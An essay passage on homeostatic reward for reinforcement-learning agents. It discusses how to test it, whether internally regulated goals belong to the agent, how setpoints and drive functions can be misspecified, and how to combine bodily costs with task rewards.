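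A fair test would measure lifetime and internal state as well as task scores. It would compare homeostatic reward with fixed points and with a table that reproduces the homeostatic rewards exactly. The table and the drive function should produce the same behaviour until the body or the world changes. Halving digestion or adding a new food would show how much the agent gains from a reward computed from its bodily state. The comparison with fixed points would show whether the shape of homeostatic reward helps even in a stable world.

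### Whose goals they are

Man and Damasio think that a machine needs something at stake before its goals can be its own. Candia-Rivera draws on a related tradition, *enactivism*, which explains cognition through an organism's active engagement with its surroundings. A living thing has to act to keep existing, and its activity maintains the body that acts. Existing robots pursue aims that others gave them. Candia-Rivera doubts that adding a value system would be enough to change this, and says that artificial systems have no existential concern. The review recommends internal variables for practical reasons, such as robustness, without claiming that they make anything matter to the machine.

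On this view, most of the agents in these experiments are not really vulnerable. When an agent in Yoshida's grid dies, the estimates it learned carry over to a new body. The program also keeps running whatever the agent's energy level, because the computer has its own power supply. A robot would be closer to being vulnerable if the only copy of what it had learned were stored in hardware that it had to keep charged and undamaged.

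The opposing view is that a simulated battery is just another number. Singh and colleagues point out that reinforcement-learning theory and algorithms do not depend on where a reward comes from or what it means. A defender of this view can add that no animal chose the body temperature it maintains, so if a goal set by something else cannot be an agent's own, animals have no goals of their own either.

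That reply works against people who object only to the designer's role, but not against the enactivists, whose argument depends on what the regulation maintains, not who chose the setpoint. An animal that keeps warm preserves the cells that keep it warm, while an agent that keeps a number near 60 preserves nothing its program needs. The opponents can accept this difference and still deny that it affects learning or behaviour, since a table of rewards could produce the same actions.

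Behavioural experiments therefore cannot settle who owns a goal, at least until the two sides agree on what ownership requires. They can test the narrower claim that vulnerability makes an agent learn better or act more carefully. Work on the homeostatic classifier tried to test this but lacked the necessary controls.

### Wrong setpoints and wrong task rewards

Sutton and Barto warn against rewarding a chess program for capturing pieces, because it might learn to capture pieces and lose the game. The designer should use reward to specify the goal, not how to achieve it. Homeostatic reward avoids some errors of this kind, but a setpoint can be wrong too. If the designer of the agent with unlimited food had chosen 95 instead of 60, the agent would stay just below the lethal level of 100, much like the agent that earns a point per meal, and the problem would not show up in its reward until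 it died.

The shape of the drive can also be wrong. Yoshida and colleagues describe models that explain psychiatric disorders this way. One treats loss of pleasure in depression as a distortion of the drive function. Suppose a meal normally reduces the drive by 9, and the effort of walking to it subtracts 5 from the reward. If the drive becomes half as steep, the meal reduces it by only 4.5, so the agent stays where it is even though it needs food as much as before. Another model represents cocaine addiction with a moving setpoint and reproduces both rising drug use and relapse. Even with a correct drive function, false body signals can mislead an agent, as saccharin did.

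A robot with only bodily reward would also be of little use to its owner. It would keep itself charged but would have no reason to deliver a parcel, or to avoid breaking a vase if the collision did not hurt it. The designer needs a task reward as well, and then has to decide how the two combine. Candia-Rivera suggests

reward = task reward − λ × bodily cost

where λ sets the weight of the body, and says that this may prevent success at the task from making up for serious internal instability. The subtraction alone cannot do that. With λ at 1, a task worth 10 points outweighs a bodily cost of 5, and a large enough task reward outweighs any finite cost. Candia-Rivera's full design adds a separate layer that puts the body's limits first, which is closer to the cost limit in Safety Gym.

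Ray and colleagues discuss the complaint that cost limits are "simply moving the alignment problem around instead of solving it", because someone still has to write the costs correctly. The same complaint applies to setpoints. Ray and colleagues reply that separating what a robot must avoid from what it should do makes the safety rules easier to reuse. A rule against hitting people is useful whatever the robot is building, while a reward for assembling one product may be useless for the next. Bodily limits can be reused too, because a robot's battery and motors have the same safe range whether it delivers parcels or collects cans. The designer can check those limits once and keep them when the task changes.
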